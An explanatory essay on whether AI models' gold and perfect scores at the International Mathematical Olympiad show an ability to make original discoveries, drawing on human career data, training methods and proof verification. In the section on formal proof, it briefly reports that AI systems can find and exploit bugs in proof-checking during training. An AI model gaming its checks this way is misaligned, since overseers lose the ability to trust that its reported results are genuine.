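# Why success at science olympiads does not show that an AI system can make original discoveries

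## The argument and the terms it needs

Science olympiads are contests in which secondary-school students solve hard problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other sciences under exam conditions. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959 and sets six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of text) had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that the result might come to look like a moon landing for AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called that comparison preposterous in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Several mathematicians objected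 more mildly that a school contest is a poor guide to research, where the aim is to find out something nobody knew.

Events have since complicated that reply. Kit Yates recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. If the sceptics of 2025 meant that language models would never help to find anything new, they were wrong. But most of them did not quite say that, and their argument about medals might still be sound.

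### The argument, step by step

Put together from what several people wrote that summer, the argument runs like this:

1. A contest problem has a short solution, which the organisers already know and which uses methods within a good contestant's reach.
2. AI models train on a great many problems of the same kind.
3. Discovery calls on abilities that a contest does not. (A discovery here means a result, concept or law that is new, correct and important to the field it belongs to.)
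4. So a gold medal does not show that a model can make discoveries.

The first premise is easy to confirm. Evan Chen, who graded scripts at both contests, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, with points for the typical kinds of partial progress. They could hardly write such a scheme without already having a solution. This helps the contestants, because a student who is stuck knows that a solution exists and that it needs no university mathematics. A researcher has no such assurance, and may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described the difference as nine hours versus nine years in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

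The best evidence for the second premise is DeepMind's own announcement, which Marcus and Davis quote. The company gave its model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and added general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI disclosed much less and stressed that its methods were general-purpose, so the premise has to be inferred for its system. That inference is safe because sixty-odd years of olympiad problems are widely available on the public web. Practice, meaning improvement that comes from training on many problems of the kind in the test, is not cheating. Riehl also practised, setting aside calculus and linear algebra in her last year of school to work on olympiad-style problems. But the more a solver has practised on one kind of problem, the less a further success on that kind reveals about how it would cope with another.

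The argument depends most on its third premise, which had the least support in 2025. Marcus and Davis write that the skills in IMO problems are sometimes useful in original mathematics but "far from the most important". Their judgement is informed (Davis placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad as a schoolboy), but they offer no measurements to support it. Even if they are right, the premise does not establish the conclusion, because different abilities can be correlated. A vocabulary test does not require the ability to write a novel, yet people who score near the bottom of one seldom write good novels.

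### Three claims that people run together

A single medalist who cannot do research is enough to show that medals do not logically imply the ability to make discoveries. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave his younger self as an example in Andy Jiang's discussion thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). The claim is true but fairly weak, because no exam score in any subject guarantees success at a different task.

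The claim that medals do not *predict* discovery is much stronger. It is a statistical claim, so anecdotes cannot settle it. Testing it in people would mean following many medallists and comparing them with similar students who missed out. For machines, it would mean comparing olympiad scores with results on research questions across a range of models. Marcus and Davis remark that many top scorers became "competent but not stellar" mathematicians, but that does not establish the claim, because most mathematicians are not stellar. We would need to know whether stellar mathematicians are more common among medallists than elsewhere. Even then, an answer for people would not apply to models without further argument, because the two have practised so differently.

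Olympiad results hardly bear on the claim that models *cannot* make discoveries, which a single real discovery would refute. The unqualified claim is now false for mathematics. In September 2026 Terence Tao, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, who wrote that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), date models' ability to do mathematical research to the same year. A narrower version of the claim survives in Daniel Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), which accepts that AI systems now resolve major open questions on their own but adds that they "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition". Litt would not count on that lasting, and he advises mathematicians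 against reorganising their profession around those skills because models improve faster than universities adapt.

It is easy to move from a claim about what medals show to a claim about what AI will achieve. Marcus and Davis were careful about what a medal shows, but in the same passage they rejected a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy." Schmidt had predicted that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. They replied that an AI system had only ever proved one theorem of middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. Their point about medals still holds, but their rejection of the forecast looks worse now than it did then, and it never followed from the point about medals.

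Some evidence points the other way. According to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold*, Junehyuk Jung, a Brown University mathematician then visiting DeepMind, took the gold medals as a sign that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems. He was roughly right. This slightly supports treating medals as a predictor, but it is a single case, and the companies changed a great deal about their models in the meantime. The medals may have been an early sign of research ability, or they may just have been an easier goal that the models reached sooner.

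### Five tasks between the contest and the discovery

"Discovery" covers work of very different kinds, and an argument about one kind may fail for another. Five tasks are worth keeping apart.

| Task | Who chooses the question | Does anyone know the answer? | What settles whether the solver is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | The organisers | Yes, and the solution is short | A marking scheme written beforehand |
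| Known-answer research question | A researcher, from real work | Yes, but nobody has published it | Comparison with the unpublished answer |
| Open problem set by others | Earlier researchers | No | A proof that experts or a computer can check |
| Question or theory of one's own | The solver | No, and perhaps nobody has asked | Whether it proves fruitful, often years later |
| Law found by experiment | The solver or someone else | In an invented world, its designer; in nature, nobody | Fresh measurements |

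Unlike an olympiad problem, a known-answer research question has no short, school-level solution, but it is still guaranteed to have an answer. An open problem lacks both the short solution and the guarantee, but somebody has already judged it worth answering and stated it precisely. People had studied the Riemann hypothesis, for example, for more than a century and a half before Claude encountered it.

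People who build theories have to supply that judgement themselves. Theory building means forming new concepts or principles from which known and unknown facts follow, and the problem may have no agreed statement until the theory exists. In experimental work, unlike in pure mathematics, the solver has to decide what to measure and deal with measurements that may be noisy or misleading.

### What training rewards and what a computer can check

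The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. At each point in an enormous body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The text includes olympiad problems and their solutions, as well as much of published science.

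Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had this stage in mind when he said in Beatrice Nolan's *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (2025) that models "are just trying to predict the most likely thing", whereas great discoveries are seldom the most likely thing. That is a fair account of pretraining, but it fits the next stage less well. In training on checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the procedure then makes the successful attempts more probable. Even an unusual line of reasoning becomes more probable if it works, provided the model produces it at least once.

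This is practice in a fairly literal sense, and it requires someone to supply both a question and a way to check the answer. Checking is trivial when the answer is a number and harder when it is a proof several pages long. There is no comparable check for whether a question was worth asking, because that depends on what other people later make of it. Litt named "unclear rewards" among the obstacles to autonomous research in a July 2025 comment that Simon Willison (2025) reposted. This is a reason to expect models to get good at answering questions before they get good at asking them, whatever one believes about machine creativity, but it does not show that they will never get good at asking them.

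Formal proof makes many more answers checkable. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The program that does the checking, called a proof assistant, involves no AI. Riehl explains in Scientific American that a mathematician who trusts it need only understand the statement of the theorem. However, Joseph Myers, who has written IMO problems out in Lean, warned in Jiang's thread that confirming a valid proof is more complicated than one might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training. More fundamentally, a proof assistant certifies only correctness, which is one part of the definition of discovery. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *After the heroes* (2026), by Neal McBurnett, quotes Buzzard's comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

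In the study of testing, validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can strongly support one conclusion and barely support another. An IMO gold medal is excellent evidence that a model can solve hard contest problems. It is evidence about discovery only if solving contest problems and making discoveries draw on the same abilities, or if the record shows that solvers who do well at one tend to do well at the other.

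### The positions as people first stated them

Alexander Wei, an OpenAI research scientist, made the case for drawing broader conclusions from the medals. He announced his company's result on 19 July 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). In posts reproduced in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he wrote that IMO problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking". He measured the advance by how long top human solvers need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 1 minute for the harder MATH set, 10 minutes for the American contest AIME, and 100 minutes for the IMO.

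Each step in that series is a factor of ten. Wei did not do the calculation, but at 2,000 working hours a year, a problem that takes a year is about three more steps along, and Riehl's nine-year problem about four. Litt's comment that month also compared times, with an hour and a half for a contest problem and months or years for good research. If contest problems and research differ only in how long they take, a few more rounds of progress will be enough to get from one to the other. If the third premise is right, being able to work for longer will not be enough, because nobody becomes good at choosing problems merely by working longer on problems that someone else chose.

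Wei also said that written proofs are long and hard to verify, so OpenAI had needed to go beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards" in training, and that it had used general-purpose methods to do so. Commenters in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* discussion doubted how much this showed. One objected that proofs are an odd example of a hard-to-verify task, since in principle anyone can translate them into a formal language and run a checker. Another had expected language models to manage such problems, which he described as challenging proofs that use routine techniques and probably no new concepts. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's method was general, because OpenAI had not published it.

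Buzzard's remark dates from the same day. Riehl's article made one sentence of it widely known: when Buzzard arrived in Cambridge with his IMO gold medal, he "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". The original, in Jiang's thread, is narrower and more tentative than the quotation suggests. Buzzard was disagreeing with Jiang's guess that general access to such a system would already help mathematicians in their research. He added that he had no opinion on whether progress would carry over from school techniques to problems that need a deep understanding of modern ideas, which he called "a big open question".

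Jiang replied, with good reason, that the toy examples and small confusions that arise in research can sometimes be reduced to self-contained questions of olympiad difficulty. An AI system with a medallist's ability might be quite useful for those, since researchers could consult it at any hour without worrying about wasting its time. Another participant, Chris Birkbeck, wanted the same computing power applied to a collection of open conjectures written in Lean. That would have addressed the question Buzzard left open far more directly than another olympiad could.

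Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia, ruled out AI making mathematical researchers obsolete because "an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, perhaps thirty intermediate ones over twenty or thirty years, each throwing a little light on a problem still out of reach, rather than the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest. He still expected AI to reshape mathematical research, rating the change seven, maybe eight, on a scale from 0 for a pocket calculator to 10 for researchers becoming obsolete. He made these remarks before the medals, in *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview by the research group Epoch AI. It was filmed at a meeting, which Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) places in May 2025, where mathematicians were writing problems for the group's FrontierMath benchmark.

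Ono's other remarks in the interview make the distinction he drew less clear. He said that computers had given the first hints of his own recent formulas for detecting prime numbers, by picking out a pattern he would have thought impossible. He also wondered whether, in his moments of insight, he had been doing biologically what neural networks do. By April 2026 he had joined Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for checking proofs, and he holds shares in it. He told Physics Today that the computer was taking over much of the routine work and should leave scientists more time for deeper questions, which is much the same division of labour he had described before.

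Wolf gives the fullest statement of the sceptical view in *The Einstein AI model*, an essay from earlier in 2025. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would compress a century of science into a few years. Wolf writes that he was a straight-A student who could foresee exam questions, but as a doctoral student he proved a mediocre researcher, who could invent only minor variations on known theory and found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He argues that a discoverer asks what follows if everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did about the sun and the earth, and that people commonly make the mistake of picturing Newton or Einstein as a good student scaled up. In his view, benchmarks with definite answers, such as FrontierMath, reward the abilities of a good student.

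Wolf wants tests of four other abilities: challenging what the model learned from its training data, taking bold counterfactual approaches, making general proposals from tiny hints, and asking non-obvious questions that open up research. He suggests giving a model a recent discovery that it cannot yet know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits that such a discovery is hard to find when models train on nearly everything people have written.

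Wolf's essay has held up better than most forecasts from that year, partly because he conceded so much. He expected AI to soon produce at least one formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count. He wrote that even a brilliant and unexpected move in Go is a good student's answer to a question set by the rules, and that the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent the game. So a proof of someone else's conjecture does not weaken his main claim. But his standard is very high. He counts one or two such breakthroughs a year in the whole of science, and nearly every working scientist fails to meet that standard.

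Wolf's argument about good students is weaker. His evidence is his own career and three famous people: Edison, whose teacher called him addled, Barbara McClintock, whose critics complained of her weird thinking, and Einstein, who failed his first entrance exam for the ETH in Zurich. These examples leave out the top students who went on to make discoveries and the weak students who never did, so nobody can tell from them whether a talent for exams helps or hinders a future scientist.

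## What olympiad results predict for people

Testing whether exam talent goes with discovery requires a list of young people drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The IMO publishes such a list, with every contestant's score. In *Invisible Geniuses*, the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used it to follow all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, including those who won nothing. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run database of theses, and publications and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and who had won a Fields Medal, which goes every four years to at most four mathematicians under 40.

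### The careers of 4,710 contestants

The average contestant scored 16 points out of 42. After allowing for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A ten-point lead was therefore associated with about 30 per cent more publications and 50 per cent more citations. Each point was also associated with a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a Fields Medal. Only about 0.2 per cent of the contestants ever won one, so the 0.3-point rise associated with a ten-point lead is larger than the average contestant's whole chance.

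Career choice explains some of this, since people who do well at mathematics contests are more likely to go into mathematics, but it can't explain all of it. Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with mathematics doctorates to about 89,000 people who earned the same degree between 1990 and 2010. The medallists still had more publications and citations on average, and the gold medallists had the most.

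In the study's appendix, Agarwal and Gaule report that each point on the two hardest problems of a contest (numbers 3 and 6) was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four. They also tested whether the medal itself helps a contestant's career by comparing contestants just above a medal cut-off with those just below it, whose scores are nearly the same. They found no sign that it does. These estimates are imprecise, and they don't measure the effect of the years of training behind the medal, which might well make someone a better mathematician.

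Still, the score leaves most of a career unexplained. Score, country and year together account for about 15 per cent of the variation in who takes a mathematics doctorate and about 0.1 per cent of the variation in who wins a Fields Medal, though any predictor of so rare an event would look weak on that measure. Among contestants within two points of the gold cut-off, about 40 per cent took a mathematics doctorate, the usual first step into mathematical research.

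In a later study, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) started with 2,125 people who had won at least one of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023, and searched for them among the past contestants of five olympiads. About 5 per cent of the prizewinners had competed, and IMO contestants had won 12.6 per cent of the mathematics prizes. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates at Caltech, which had the highest rate of the ten leading universities in the comparison.

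Contestants from the other olympiads won far fewer prizes. Those from the chemistry olympiad had won one, and those from the biology olympiad none. The biology contest began only in 1990, so its contestants may not have had enough time to win prizes, but the chemistry contest dates from 1968. Many of the chemistry contestants also stayed in science. About two thirds of the top hundred scorers in 2000 went on to a doctorate, the same share as in mathematics. Doing well at the chemistry olympiad therefore predicted becoming a scientist but did not visibly predict major discoveries, at least as measured by prizes. One possible reason is that laboratory science depends more on equipment and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics. They leave the question open, and suggest that mathematics contests may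 draw on a larger pool of students.

### A third of one group, one in 150 of the other

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that 11 of the 34 mathematicians who won Fields Medals between 1990 and 2022 had won IMO gold. Two of the four winners in 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had also won IMO gold, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). That makes 13 of 38, or about a third. This fraction is not a gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal.

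The table below uses invented but roughly realistic round numbers. It covers thirty years in which 50 people a year win IMO gold and one mathematician a year wins a Fields Medal.

| Illustrative numbers | Won a Fields Medal | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medallists | 10 | 1,490 | 1,500 |
| Other people with mathematics doctorates | 20 | 119,980 | 120,000 |

A third of the Fields Medallists (10 of 30) had won IMO gold, but only one gold medallist in 150 (10 of 1,500) won a Fields Medal. The two shares differ because there were 50 times as many gold medallists as Fields Medallists. A gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal was therefore small, even though it was 40 times that of someone in the table's second row, whose chance was one in 6,000.

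The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page lists 54 gold medals in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 72 in 2025, while Fields Medals average at most one a year. Even if every Fields Medal went to a former gold medallist, nearly all gold medallists would go without. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that gold medallists are fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten top mathematics departments. Their comparison included only 145 gold medallists, so one or two Fields Medals more or less would shift the figure noticeably. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Fields Medal's age limit may also make olympiad success look more predictive than it is, because the limit favours people who showed promise early.

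Most discoveries come from people who never win a Fields Medal, so one in 150 also badly understates a gold medallist's chance of discovering something. About two thirds of recent Fields Medallists had no IMO gold, so people don't need one to do great mathematics. Emily Riehl did not make the US team in her last year of school and, as she wrote in Scientific American, "became a tenured mathematics professor anyway".

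### How mathematicians compare the two activities

In *On requests for career advice*, Terence Tao, who won IMO gold as a boy, describes contests as "very different activities" from learning mathematics or doing research. He warns students not to expect research problems to be as neat as olympiad problems. He says someone with olympiad training might finish individual steps quickly, but most of a solution is likely to come from slower work, such as reading the literature, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples.

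The Fields Medallist William Thurston complained in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that contests reward being quick at the expense of being deep, and favour puzzles with a hidden trick over realistic problems that need persistence. He compared them to spelling bees. Good spelling has some connection with good writing, but a state spelling champion may have no talent for writing, and some fine writers can't spell. The career data suggest that contests are more closely connected to research than this comparison implies, since top olympiad contestants have gone on to win major mathematics prizes at dozens of times the rate of mathematics graduates.

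In *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, the IMO grader Evan Chen (2016) agreed that olympiads are very different from research but wished people would stop saying so. He saw no reason to judge contests by their use to research, just as nobody thinks less of a table tennis champion for not being world-class at tennis. He added that both sides of the debate agreed that olympiads and research were "not so correlated". Agarwal and Gaule's data, published four years later, show a stronger correlation than both sides assumed.

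The relation may also change as contests do. Tanya Khovanova, an IMO gold medallist who now teaches research to school students, recalls in *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026) that when she was young, organisers in different countries could reuse one another's best ideas. She writes that someone now posts the solution to an interesting problem within an hour, and she thinks this has made fresh and elegant problems harder to devise. Agarwal and Gaule's contestants had all competed by 2000. Students who prepare with today's online archives may get the same scores for somewhat different reasons.

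### Why the correlation may not carry over to models

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* is about language models, but its introduction cites the link with Fields Medals and the fifty-fold figure. Both are correct, but they are facts about people. Whether a high score also predicts later achievement for a model depends on why the two go together in people.

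Part of the reason olympiad results predict research success in people must be that some of the same traits help with both. A seventeen-year-old who solves five IMO problems probably learns fast, enjoys mathematics and can work on a problem for hours, all of which will still be useful in research at thirty. Chen thinks the training also teaches students to work hard even when they might fail, and gives them friends much like those they would meet at a top university. A model can reach the same score without any of this. Riehl points out that models often generate many solutions and submit the one they grade highest, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only the best solution.

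Models have also had far more practice, and simple algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that a score is the sum of ability and practice, and that the two are unrelated. The share of the variation in scores that comes from ability is then

V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(practice)),

where V stands for variance, the usual measure of how much something varies. Say that practice varies a quarter as much as ability among human contestants. Ability then accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the variation in their scores. In a mixed group of people and machines whose practice varies nine times as much as their ability, the share falls to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented and the model is crude, but the same 35 points would tell us much less about ability in the second group than in the first.

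Even among people, the same score does not always predict the same career. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries had 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. Poorer universities and better-paid work outside science are likely causes. Agarwal and Gaule also considered that contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the IMO, so that a given score reflects less ability, though they noted that rich countries presumably have better training camps. Their data cannot separate these explanations. But if circumstances can change what a score predicts among teenagers sitting the same exam, the difference between a teenager and a language model could easily change it more.

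The human correlation also connects a test taken at school with work done over the following decades. Deng won his IMO gold in 2006 and his Fields Medal in 2026, with a whole mathematical education in between. Kevin Buzzard was no help to Cambridge's researchers when he arrived with his gold medal, but he later became a research mathematician. His medal was a sign of what he might learn to do. When people say that a model's medal shows it can make discoveries, they usually mean the model as it is now. The model has already been trained on a great deal of research mathematics, though, which few seventeen-year-olds have read.

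There is some informal evidence that models can have one skill without another that usually accompanies it in people. Beckett Bradford, a New York high school student, spent about forty minutes solving a problem Bradford had invented, and GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution in about three. But Bradford writes in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026) that this skill at solving problems "translate[s] poorly" to writing good olympiad problems, whereas former contestants run many excellent contests. This is one student's experience, and writing contest problems is not research. Still, it is the kind of gap one would expect if models got their scores in a different way from people.

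### Contest skill as a part of research

A model's olympiad score is still relevant to research. Jiang told Buzzard that some research questions are about the size of an olympiad problem, and Tao's remark about individual steps suggests the same. A model that can do those steps is useful whether or not it shares a medallist's other traits. It has practised on far more problems than any student could, but that doesn't make a lemma it proves any less correct. The score directly samples this part of research, so it is informative even if the correlation seen in people doesn't hold for models.

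How much this helps a model do research depends on how much of research consists of olympiad-sized steps. If they take up a fifth of the time on a project (an invented figure), a machine that did them instantly would shorten the project by a fifth. It would make the work ten times faster only if they took up at least nine tenths of the time. Tao's description suggests that the share is fairly small for a human mathematician. It might be larger for a model, which could try thousands of ways of breaking a problem into olympiad-sized pieces and discard those that fail, while a person would have to choose a few carefully.

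## Olympiad gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026

Each of the six IMO problems is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants get problems 1 to 3 on the first day and problems 4 to 6 on the second, and the last problem of each day is usually the hardest. The organisers choose the medal cut-offs after the marking and aim to give gold to about one contestant in twelve, so the gold cut-off varies from year to year. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. A score of 30 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but silver in 2025.

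### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs. Together they solved four problems and finished one point short of gold (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind entered language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Both got full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no marks on problem 6.

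According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), DeepMind's 2025 score was officially certified, while former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. In the announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of normal length and no tools or internet.

AI systems achieved perfect scores at the IMO in July 2026. On 21 July, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网, carried Huawei's announcement and a message from Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming "a perfect score of 42 points". A day later, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported the same score for Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote.

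Xiaohongshu and Huawei have each been called the first company to achieve a perfect score with AI. Xiaohongshu claimed that no large language model had ever done so before under the IMO's official marking. That may be compatible with Huawei's claim, because Huawei did not enter a general-purpose model. It entered an agent (software that runs a model repeatedly and lets it use tools) built for contests, with programs for symbolic algebra and for drawing geometric figures, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a news agency story, reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, that they had to submit by a deadline, and that Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade any human help. Seven of the 666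 students got full marks.

Others soon reported similar scores from their own tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the exam to four models and said that all four scored 42. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that solved all six problems in a formal version. It also scored 30 out of 30 on the 2026 physics olympiad, 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry and 600 out of 600 in informatics. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that a small model whose weights anyone can download scored 30 points. The run cost about 1/140 as much as one with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

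| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Gold cut-off | Official IMO marking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | No |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | No |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | Yes |
| 2026 | Contest agent (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | Yes |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | Yes |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra pipeline (Nvidia) | 30 | 29 | Yes |
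| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (run by Cline) | 30 | 29 | No |

### Why the 2025 medals showed reliability

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published three weeks after the 2025 contest, starts from Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two had a problem as hard as the sixth.

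AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. DeepMind's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that spring's US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems were therefore too easy to reveal a new ability, and the sixth was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out very little.

Epoch AI reached the same view from the proofs themselves. Problem 3, the hardest of the five that the models solved, concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for all pairs of positive integers. Trying prime numbers in the condition is an obvious step that soon gets a contestant most of the way to a solution, and the models took it. Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered. No language model found the right answer, which is 2,112 rather than the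 natural guess of 4,048.

Epoch AI was impressed, however, that each model had a single submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A model with an 80 per cent chance of a flawless proof on each of five problems would get all five only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). At 95 per cent per problem, it would get all five 77 per cent of the time. That improvement would take it from a probable silver to a probable gold without it solving any problem that it could not sometimes solve before. Wei had said that the IMO demanded a new level of creative thinking, but on this account the models won gold mostly by not making mistakes.

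A weakness of the analysis is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest on the exam, yet none of the publicly available models that had taken the test solved it. A human contestant sees that one of the lines in the problem must run along a side of a triangle, deletes that line and has a smaller copy of the same problem. The two gold-medal models reached this point through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guesses that they simply had more time to find this longer route, which is plausible, but at least on this problem they did something the public models could not.

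The perfect scores of 2026 are harder to discount, because that year's exam had problems that separated strong systems from weaker ones. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the exam, in which the weaker models failed to solve problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs with agent software. Nvidia's system got one point on problem 3 and one on problem 6. The systems with 42 points solved both, so they did more than avoid slips on medium-difficulty problems. However, they were still solving contest problems, for which they had practised.

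### How practice raises a score

Most companies say little about how they train their systems for olympiads. Moshkov and colleagues at Nvidia published nearly everything about their training, including the problems and the computer time used, so their system is a good example to follow from start to finish.

Practice begins in pretraining, when every solution in the training text makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar text. A famous problem may appear in dozens of places, and the model may become able to reproduce its solution nearly word for word. A less famous problem may only make the model more likely to try a certain method when certain words appear.

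Nvidia then added two kinds of targeted training. For the first, the team took about 15,800 hard problems from an online olympiad forum and had another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write and revise proofs of them. After filtering, this gave 414,890 worked examples for one copy of Nvidia's model to imitate. Of these, 58,543 were first attempts at a proof. More than half showed how to check an existing proof, and most of the rest showed how to repair a faulty proof or assess a check of one.

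The team trained a second copy of the model by reinforcement learning. The copy made sixteen attempts at each problem, and a language model scored them. In the simplest form of this method, the probability of an attempt with reward r is adjusted in proportion to r minus the average reward for that problem. Suppose right attempts earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25, so the adjustment is proportional to +0.75 for right attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team therefore kept only the 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one, two or three of four tries.

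A model can also get help at the exam, as DeepMind's did in 2025 when it was given solutions and hints. Even very small hints can matter a lot. A commenter in the forum thread *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* wrote that he would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 even contained the number 6. The answers to that problem are all multiples of 6.

Then there is the option of trying many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

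1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nvidia's system began each problem with 384 attempts. Even if p were only 1 per cent, this formula would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one correct proof among them.

The system then has to find that proof without an answer key. Nvidia had its own models judge each proof sixteen times and accepted it only if every judgement rated it perfect. On a difficult sample of 300 proofs, this rule accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong proofs and rejected about 81 per cent of the right ones, as classified by three other companies' models. Such strictness makes sense because accepting a wrong proof can end the search, whereas rejecting a right one only delays it. If no proof passed, the system used the criticisms to revise its best attempts, for up to eight rounds.

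In practice, the attempts are far from independent. On 30 test problems, doubling the number of attempts by one copy of the model from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted problems from 13 to 14. Adding 64 attempts by the differently trained copy used about the same computing power, raised the number to 15 and increased the marks by much more. Asking a model again doesn't help much if it never comes up with the idea a problem needs.

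Changing only the software around a model can raise its score enough to earn a medal. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's own agent software and 32.0 in a different agent. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve and gained only 2.0 points. Software had made a similar difference in 2025. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, found that the best public models scored slightly less than 40 per cent on that year's IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, and when two researchers put it in a loop of checking and revising, with no extra training, it solved five of the six problems.

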